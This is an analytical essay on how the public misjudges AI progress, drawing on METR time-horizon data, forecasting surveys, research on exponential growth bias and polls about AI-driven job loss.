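# How public underestimation and overestimation of AI progress affect democratic preparation

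## What counts as misjudging AI progress, and what counts as preparing for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or reading a medical scan. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems and release stronger ones several times a year. The abilities of these systems, and how quickly they change, matter for employment, schooling, security and public spending. Most people have no time to study the evidence. Voters, workers, students, employers and legislators act on what they believe about AI, and they can underestimate or overestimate its progress.

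People underestimate AI when they believe it is less capable, or improving more slowly, than the best available evidence indicates, and overestimate it when they believe it is more capable or improving faster. Beliefs are judged against the evidence at the time, so a reasonable belief can become an error if it isn't updated. For example, the belief that AI can write a short program but not a long one was reasonable in 2023 but is an underestimate in late 2026.

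Calibration is a separate standard that measures how closely the probabilities people give to events match how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. Judging calibration requires many forecasts, and few people outside forecasting tournaments make that many. Researchers therefore tend to compare the public's answers with measured AI capability or with specialists' forecasts, although tests cover only some kinds of work and specialists make mistakes too.

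### Four beliefs that polls run together

A person's view of AI includes at least four beliefs: what AI systems can do when tested; how fast that capability improves; how it spreads into firms, offices and daily life; and whether the effects will be good. The spread, called diffusion, usually lags behind capability. Test results are evidence about capability and its rate of improvement, while employment records and surveys of firms are evidence about diffusion. No measurement settles whether the effects will be good, because that depends partly on what a person values and partly on what governments and companies do.

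Poll questions often mix people's estimates of AI's speed with their tolerance for it. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked US adults about the pace of AI development. According to the AP's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". An answer of "too fast" compares the speed a person perceives with the speed they would accept. People can therefore choose it even if they think AI is barely improving, as long as they don't want it to improve at all. They can also expect great progress without considering it too fast. A 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, for example, told the AP that she expects AI to keep progressing and that the speed doesn't bother her. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with only about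 half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The answers don't show whether those gaps come from different estimates of the speed or different tolerance for it.

Suppose Maria, a payroll clerk, tried a free chatbot two years ago, got a broken spreadsheet formula, and concluded that AI can only write a few lines of code for a programmer to fix. She underestimates coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. She is also very worried about AI and believes it has already taken a third of American jobs. Without new jobs to replace them, that would leave a larger share of the workforce unemployed than the Great Depression did, so she greatly overestimates the losses. Test results would raise her opinion of coding agents and employment statistics would lower her estimate of the jobs lost, but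 she might still be worried after seeing both. A pollster who asked only how worried she was would not discover either mistake.

### Measuring capability and its speed

To call Maria's view of coding agents an underestimate, one needs a measure of what they can do. The most widely cited one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of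 success p on a task that takes a human t minutes is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here a rises with the system's overall ability, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which a − b ln t equals zero, so t = e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter.

People easily misread a time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists many cautions. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times used to measure difficulty come from workers new to the project, who are closer to a fresh contractor than to an experienced employee. The tasks are self-contained, mostly technical, and easy for a computer to score, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do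 a day of anyone's job. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Doubling time measures how fast the horizon grows. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so modest differences in d produce large differences in annual growth. The original paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration after 2024. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new evaluation software, and its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty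 and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to The Information's account of that update, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
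|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, since 2019 | about 7 months | about 3 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2024, older tasks | 109 days | about 10 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal relays it | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The growth estimate rose from tenfold to seventeenfold in January because the measuring instrument changed, while the AI systems stayed the same. This is a reason to treat any single figure with caution, especially the newest ones. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. A strong system passes nearly every task in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success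 rate drops to half. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help. But timing several professionals on week-long work is expensive, METR already relied on expert estimates for some of its older tasks, and an error in the assumed human time directly affects the estimated horizon.

The scale also has a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may reflect this flat stretch. It can't explain the growth since systems passed 30 minutes, however, because the relation was close to linear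 elsewhere.

A larger doubt concerns work that no computer can score. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, its agents had an estimated success rate of 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, which are far shorter than a week. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of infrastructure code. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly mislead people about how capable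 AI is and how fast it will improve.

Naam seems right about the level of AI capability, at least for anyone who reads the horizon as a measure of ordinary work, but the case about growth is weaker. OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March to 46%, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. These are the company's estimates about itself, but they describe fast improvement on messy work too. Naam replies that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The evidence therefore supports rapid improvement on well-specified technical tasks and slower, uneven improvement elsewhere.

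Outsiders cannot check some of the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the central data as proprietary. A citizen who doubts the finding is therefore not misjudging evidence available to the public.

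### Where the public stands

The best recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and also surveys members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May. The table's impact scale is Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which 7 is the technology of a decade (credit cards), 8 that of a century (electricity) and 9 that of a millennium (agriculture).

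| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Impact of AI by 2040, scale of 1 to 10 (mean) | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

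The three groups made similar forecasts for the end of 2026, and all of them were probably too low. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two groups' medians.

The groups' forecasts diverge over the longer run. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take less than half a year if each doubling took four months, and under ten months at the original paper's rate of seven. The public's median date of 2037 implies a doubling time of nearly eight years. The trend could break, and many respondents had presumably never heard of METR before being asked. Still, METR saw no sign of slowing in its data, and the public underestimates how fast AI is improving at software work. One possible cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to project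 compounding growth as if it were closer to a straight line.

Experts can make the same error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts she had made only a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". Experts also see a large gap between completing long tasks and general competence. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The experts who expected eight-hour tasks by 2030 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

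Eight years earlier, the public had instead expected faster progress than AI researchers did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports 2,000 Americans' forecasts of when machines would perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given a 50% chance by 2061.

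The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained so large a gap, and pointed to a pilot survey with similar results. But the pilot wording they quote refers to "the intelligence of an average human being", which is looser than the researchers' version, so the pilot does little to rule out wording as the explanation. Wording can move such dates by decades. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, and of the full automation of all occupations by 2116.

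Even with that allowance, the public's date of 2026 was too early. The year is almost over, and models cannot design a useful evaluation for METR's staff, so they fall short of being better than the median human at almost everything. Meanwhile, the experts' date has moved closer to the public's, from 2061 to 2047.

How worried people are about AI doesn't show how accurately they judge its progress. In 2018, 34% of Americans expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful, while somewhat more than a quarter expected it to be good. The public was more pessimistic than experts in both 2018 and 2026, but its forecasts of when AI would advance were much earlier than the experts' in 2018 and later than theirs in 2026. The questions and samples differ, so this isn't a measured reversal, but people can plainly be pessimistic whether they overestimate or underestimate the speed of progress.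 People can also worry about AI while doubting its potential. In a 2024 Swedish survey of 1,026 people by Fors Connolly and colleagues, 72% thought AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, yet 41% expected it to cause a very large rise in unemployment. These answers are compatible because AI can displace many workers without being able to replace every one.

The public underestimates AI in some ways but not in others. It underestimates the pace of progress on long software tasks, but it did not underestimate general machine intelligence in 2018. People who, like Maria, believe AI has caused job losses that haven't happened are overestimating its effect on jobs.

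### What preparation is, and who does it

Preparation means steps taken before a change arrives that reduce its harm or increase its benefit. Voters prepare by choosing candidates and pressing them for action. Workers can save, retrain or bargain over how an employer introduces AI. Legislatures pass laws, fund public agencies that understand the technology, and design insurance for people who lose their jobs. Employers train staff and test systems before relying on them, and students choose which subjects and skills to learn. Concern about AI, or a wish for the government to prepare, doesn't count as preparation until someone acts on it. In the AP-NORC poll, for example, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect the workforce.

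The four beliefs matter differently to each of these people. A student choosing a four-year degree needs to judge what AI will be able to do when the degree ends and whether employers will have adopted it by then; what it can do today is a poor guide. An employer deciding whether to hand a task to AI next month mainly needs to know what it can do now. For a legislature, much depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. Suppose a retraining programme has a lead time of four years. Legislators who think the change it addresses is ten years away will believe they have six years to spare. If the change is really three years away, they are already a year late.

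That possibility is the core of the argument that underestimation leaves a democracy unprepared. The argument has four premises: many citizens expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, this weakens their demand for action, legislatures act late without that demand, and AI changes things fast enough for the delay to do harm. The opposing argument is that when people expect too much too soon, they panic, officials write premature rules for systems that don't exist or work differently from what the rules assume, governments and firms waste money, and warnings that don't come true make the public less willing to listen to later ones. Either argument could fail because one of its premises is false. Both can also be right, since a legislature may act too late on one matter and too early on another.

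## Why people underestimate growth that compounds

The public's forecasts imply that AI's time horizon doubles much more slowly than METR has measured. Part of that gap may come from an arithmetic error called exponential growth bias. When a quantity grows by a constant factor, each increase is larger than the last, but most people expect the increases to be roughly equal. The gap may also be wider because people can follow a calculation and still reject a result they dislike.

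### A forecast from two measurements

If a quantity starts at H0 and doubles every d months, its value after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete rises from 30 minutes to 1 hour in four months. A straight-line forecast for the next two years adds 30 minutes in each of the six four-month periods, which gives 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 hours. If the length instead keeps doubling every four months, it reaches 2^6 = 64 hours. If each later doubling takes seven months, it reaches 2^(24/7), or about 11 hours.

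A straight-line forecast falls further below compounding growth when growth is faster or the forecast looks further ahead, because both increase n, the number of doublings since the first measurement. If someone watches one doubling and extends a straight line from there, the line reaches H0 × (1 + n) while the compounding quantity reaches H0 × 2^n, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2^n / (1 + n). The table gives examples of this error.

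| Forecast made | Line too low by, if doubling takes 7 months | Line too low by, if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 years ahead | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 3 years ahead | 9.9 times | 93 times |

The error is easy to miss at first. Four months after the 1-hour measurement, a linear projection gives 1.5 hours, while doubling every four months gives 2. An employer choosing software for the next few months loses little by assuming linear growth, but a student who assumes it when choosing a four-year degree could be wrong by a factor of 26 at the slower doubling rate and nearly 600 at the faster one.

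### From pollution figures to savings accounts

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people pollution figures that grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year and asked them to predict the figure for the tenth year. If the growth continued, the figure would be about 22,000, but 90% of participants answered less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, model such answers by assuming that people apply a constant growth factor that is much too small. Where the true yearly factor is e^b, theirs is αe^(βb), with α equal to 1 or slightly more and β typically below 0.2. For the pollution figures b was 1, so people treated growth of 172% a year as if it were roughly 22% or less. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that a polynomial,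 such as the square or cube of elapsed time, describes people's answers better. The choice of model matters for long forecasts because an exponential grows by the same percentage every year, even when its growth factor is too small, while a polynomial's percentage growth keeps shrinking.

How researchers present growth also affects people's answers. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the series fell instead of rising, as when population density is given as land per person instead of people per square mile. With falling numbers, about a quarter of participants met the statistical standard. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found less bias when they gave people doubling times instead of daily growth rates. METR already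 reports AI progress in doubling times, the better of those two formats. But knowing about the bias wasn't enough to prevent it. Among the participants who received growth rates, 83% believed that other people would underestimate the number of cases, and they still underestimated it themselves.

The bias also affects people's finances. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman brought it into economics in 2009, using a question about interest rates from two US household surveys. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) recounts their finding that households with larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to income, lower savings rates and lower net worth. Stango and Zinman later found that the most biased borrowers paid rates closer to those of the least biased when the law required lenders to disclose the annual rate and the authorities enforced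 it. Enforced disclosure seems to have protected borrowers without teaching them to calculate compound interest, since they no longer had to work out the rate themselves.

Levy and Tasoff also provide a formula for partial bias. Let α (a different quantity from Wagenaar's) measure how accurately a person perceives compounding, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who sees it correctly. At a constant growth rate i over T periods, the person believes that one unit grows to

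p = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

If the rate varies, the first term becomes the product of (1 + αi) over all periods and the second becomes the sum of (1 − α)i. In the AI example, i is 100% per four-month period, and seven periods separate the 30-minute measurement from the forecast date. Someone with α = 1 expects 64 hours, someone with α = 0 expects 4, and someone with α = 0.5 expects about 10. The last answer is close to the 11 hours that someone with perfect arithmetic would give if they thought doublings took seven months. A pollster with only the answer couldn't tell whether the respondent had miscalculated or expected slower progress.

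In a sample representative of the US population, Levy and Tasoff estimated that about a third of people had an α of 0 and that 96% were below 1. The bias appeared even though participants were paid for accurate answers, worked online, and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Education, age and a graphical explanation of compounding made no difference. Among people of similar income, education and age, full accuracy was associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets than full bias, although a correlation can't show that the bias caused the difference. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, suggests that calculators help so little because they prevent arithmetic mistakes but don't correct a misunderstanding of what to calculate. Participants in that study also strongly overestimated how accurate they were.

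### Meikle's studies of forecasts about AI

Nathan Meikle, then a doctoral student at the University of Utah, was, to his knowledge, the first to study the bias in the context of technological progress. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) reports six studies of Americans who were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and earned between 10 and 30 cents.

In September 2017 he asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or whether they already could. He counted four as clearly done. The median answer was 2020 for three of these, which were matching images, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors. It was 2030 for the fourth, identifying types of cancer. Between 5% and 15% of participants answered "never". For four other tasks that he thought computers had arguably done, such as writing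 news articles that readers can't distinguish from human ones, the medians ran from 2025 to 2030.

This suggests that many participants had missed recent developments, but it doesn't show that they misjudge compounding. Meikle acknowledges that the choice of tasks also matters. The cancer item is doubtful. He cites a television interview about IBM's Watson system, which had found the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases. Choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying a cancer, so a participant who thought computers couldn't yet identify cancers wasn't clearly wrong.

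His second study went against his prediction that the public would give later dates than AI experts. He asked 388 members of the public questions from earlier surveys of experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer that passes as human in an hour of typed conversation, it was 2030, compared with 2040. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the 2018 GovAI survey, in which the public also expected faster progress than researchers did. Misjudging compound growth evidently doesn't make a person's AI forecasts late, and most people probably don't reach such dates by extrapolating a number.

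The third study tested the arithmetic directly. Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what an imaginary $1 bank deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six yearly growth rates. The table covers four of the rates; at the other two, 250% and 500%, at least 94% of answers were too low.

| Yearly growth | Correct value after 20 years | Answers too low | Correct value after 40 years | Answers too low |
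|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $87 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.1 trillion | 94.9% |

For $1 growing at 50% a year for 40 years, the median error that Meikle reports implies a median answer of about $135. Simple interest would give $21, and the correct answer is about $11 million, so people typically accounted for some compounding, but far too little. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, $135 corresponds to an α of about 0.25.

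Asking people to guess without a calculator is a harsh test. Meikle notes that people judging technology can do the calculation, and a legislator has staff who can do it. But that helps only if someone thinks to calculate, and most of Levy and Tasoff's participants still made mistakes when they could use any tool.

### Rejecting an answer because it is unwelcome

Mistakes in arithmetic can't explain why people disagree with a result that someone else calculated for them. Meikle's other three studies are about motivated reasoning, people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want to be true.

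In the fourth study, 802 participants chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied after 50 years. If a person thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year, the implication was that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with this implication was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

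Participants thus resisted a conclusion about humans somewhat more than one about chimpanzees, although they had supplied the growth rate themselves. The effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variation in answers, or 3% among those who chose fast growth. Both averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards agreeing even when the conclusion was that computers would overtake humans. They may also simply have found it easier to believe that a computer will surpass a chimpanzee, regardless of what they hoped.

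The fifth study varied the consequences. Meikle asked 639 people whether they agreed with four forecasts, for example that by 2060 computers or robots will be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. Some read only the forecast, while others also read that it would free people to pursue their passions or that it would create mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 for the pleasant versions and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Any added consequence makes a statement harder to accept, since more has to be true, but the pleasant ones barely changed agreement. This suggests that people rejected forecasts because they disliked the consequences, though some of the unpleasant consequences were also less likely to follow. For example, self-driving cars would let people sleep on the way to work, but a ban on human driving would also need a law.

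In the sixth study, 909 people judged whether computers would eventually help with essentially all jobs, bringing prosperity, or replace humans in them, bringing poverty. Agreement averaged 4.09 for the first outcome and 3.48 for the second. Meikle also varied how fast the number of affected jobs grew and gave the year when all jobs would be affected at that rate: 4516 for a constant number each year, 2101 for 10% growth and 2055 for 50%. People agreed somewhat less with 2055 than with 4516, which he attributes to exponential growth bias. But people who doubt that a trend will last also have good reason to find the earlier date less likely. He had also predicted that the bias would be worse for unwelcome outcomes, but the data didn't support this. So there is no sign that disliking an answer makes people worse at the arithmetic, and the two mechanisms appear to work separately.

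Meikle later published the argument in an article, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024). It reports two experiments with several hundred Americans and again finds that people reject unwelcome implications of growth rates they predicted, according to the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. The release also accidentally illustrates the arithmetic problem. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

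Someone trying to correct an underestimate needs to know what caused it. Suppose Maria, the payroll clerk, accepts that task lengths double every four months and guesses that they will reach ten hours in two years. Writing out the six doublings, from one hour to 64, would correct her. If she then says 64 hours can't happen because she would lose her job, more arithmetic won't help, and dwelling on the job losses might make her resist harder. If she says the trend may slow down, she has made neither mistake.

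### What correcting the bias did during COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, psychologists could test whether correcting the bias changes political opinions. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, which they reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*.

The researchers first asked participants to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. Participants overestimated the early days and underestimated the later ones, so they misjudged the shape of the outbreak more than its size. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which the researchers link to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus.

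In the second study, some participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more, than those who had not read the warning (p = 0.019). In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who forecast day 15 directly. They were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024), and a statistical analysis traced that support to their higher estimates. The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the shift in support was. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting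 the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the forecasting experiment with German students in November 2020. They found a similar bias, and a simple teaching aid again reduced it and raised approval of restrictions.

Journalists can easily apply the method to AI by replacing "doubles every four months" with the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 hours, as the third study did for infections. It is much less clear that this would also change opinions about policy. Lammers and colleagues suspect that correction worked, where earlier attempts had failed, because the virus threatened people personally and filled the news. The remedy was also obvious, because more infections meant more sick people and keeping one's distance reduced infections. A longer time horizon for AI doesn't point to any one policy. Someone who learns that AI will soon handle week-long software tasks might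 want wage insurance, stricter safety testing, faster adoption, or nothing. People could also check a forecast about the virus within days, but they would have to wait years to check a forecast about AI in 2029.

### When a straight line is the better forecast

The pandemic also shows the limits of extending a curve. The United States had about 200,000 cases by the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have exceeded the country's population in early May. Growth slows as fewer people remain to be infected and as people change their behaviour. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most exponential processes reach such a limit, so an S-shaped curve may fit better in the long run. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a linear forecast is more accurate there than an exponential one.

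Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had passed its fastest point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at that point. GPT-5 reached a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about four and a half hours. The simple S-curve failed as a forecast, because by November 2026 METR was reporting horizons of about a working week. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that can hardly account for so large a difference.

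Ge and colleagues' explanation of why it might have worked is harder to dismiss. They treat an AI system's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. The product can look exponential for years if one takes off as the other flattens, but it stops looking exponential when no new technology takes over. They estimated that reasoning would improve fastest in June 2026 and then slow down. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown, but only a few months have passed. Ge and colleagues also did not claim to offer a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

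Even if growth keeps compounding, an exponential forecast can be less accurate than a straight line if it assumes too short a doubling time. In the worked example, the straight line gave 4 hours and four-month doubling gave 64. If doublings instead take seven months and the actual figure is 11 hours, the straight line is too low by a factor of 2.7 and the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of 5.9. The straight line is more accurate whenever later doublings take more than six months on average. A forecast that extends the fastest recent rate should therefore allow for a slower one.

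A correct benchmark forecast may still tell us little about the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the relationship between measurable scores and general intelligence as unclear. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that people fail to understand exponential growth, but it moves too easily from a measured trend to general capability when it infers from the seven-month doubling of task length that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. A system that completes tasks three times as long isn't three times as capable in any general sense, and the same paper says that whether the trend applies to real-world tasks "remains to be seen".

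Enthusiasts sometimes ignore the possibility that growth has limits. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for treating exponential growth as a property of technology itself. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* is more careful, acknowledging that AI may plateau and that the case for continued growth is weaker than it was for COVID-19. But it points out that something that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. At that rate, a task length of one hour would grow to about 500 working years. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and it is hard to know what the number would mean.

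Forecasts of AI progress on technical tests over a few years have more often been too low than too high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest held by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, in which professional forecasters predicted progress on two difficult tests, MATH and MMLU. They greatly underestimated it, and they did so again in his contest for 2023, when AI experts were further off than the forecasters. Errors in calculating compound growth are unlikely to be the main reason, because scores on such tests stop at 100% and these people knew how to do the calculation. For forecasts of one to three years on well-defined technical work, an exponential curve with a range of doubling times is a better starting point than a straight line.

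## Why workers expect AI to take other people's jobs

Meikle's participants were slower to accept forecasts they disliked, and people especially dislike the prospect of losing their own job. National polls appear to show the same reluctance, since most people expect AI to destroy jobs but few expect to lose theirs. This may be a bias, as commentators often say, but most of the polls they rely on can't show that, because workers who judged the risk perfectly could give the same answers.

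### How the question changes the gap

When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in June whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years, 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% said more. The share saying fewer rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), by researchers working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports a December 2025 survey that asked American household heads about both their own job and their industry. Just over 10% of workers rated their agreement with the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" at 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, about twice the share of a year earlier. Yet 60% expected AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in their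 industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, only 3% were worried about their own job, while 65% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry.

Workers' answers about their own jobs vary greatly with the wording of the question. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 1,309 employed Americans chose one of five descriptions of how AI will affect their job. 6% chose "AI will replace my job", while 34% expected no effect, 34% expected help with some tasks, and 24% expected the job to become harder or less satisfying. A worker who thought there was a 30% chance that AI would replace their job would probably have picked one of the milder answers.

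Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed people in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, and used a lower threshold, counting every worker who thought replacement at least "somewhat likely". Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers for a probability. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a poll that also covered other members of the household. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) gives a ten-year national forecast, compared with Pew's 20-year one.

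| What people were answering about | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 71% |
| "Widespread job losses" in the US within ten years | Verasight | 68% |
| AI-related layoffs or fewer workers in own industry | Bracha and colleagues | 60% |
| Self or someone in the household out of work | Reuters | 53% |
| Own job, replacement at least somewhat likely within ten years | Jacobs | 37% |
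| Own job, average probability of loss within two years | Hartley and colleagues | 20% |
| Own job, worried about losing it | Bracha and colleagues | 10% |
| Own job, "AI will replace my job" | Ipsos | 6% |

Compared with Pew's 71%, the gap is 65 points using the Ipsos question and 18 using the Reuters one.

Few employed Americans say they have lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeff Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports on a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had landed a kind of job that didn't exist before AI. Because the survey included only people with work, it missed those who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Dixon is still analysing what these workers expect in future.

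The gap also appears outside the United States, though not everywhere. YouGov surveyed workers in four countries for *Inside the AI Blind Spot* (2025) by Udemy, which sells online courses. In the UK, 70% of workers were concerned about AI's effect on the economy and 39% about its effect on their own occupation, according to Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*. The US figures were 72% and 47%. Jacobs also found that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, but Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite.

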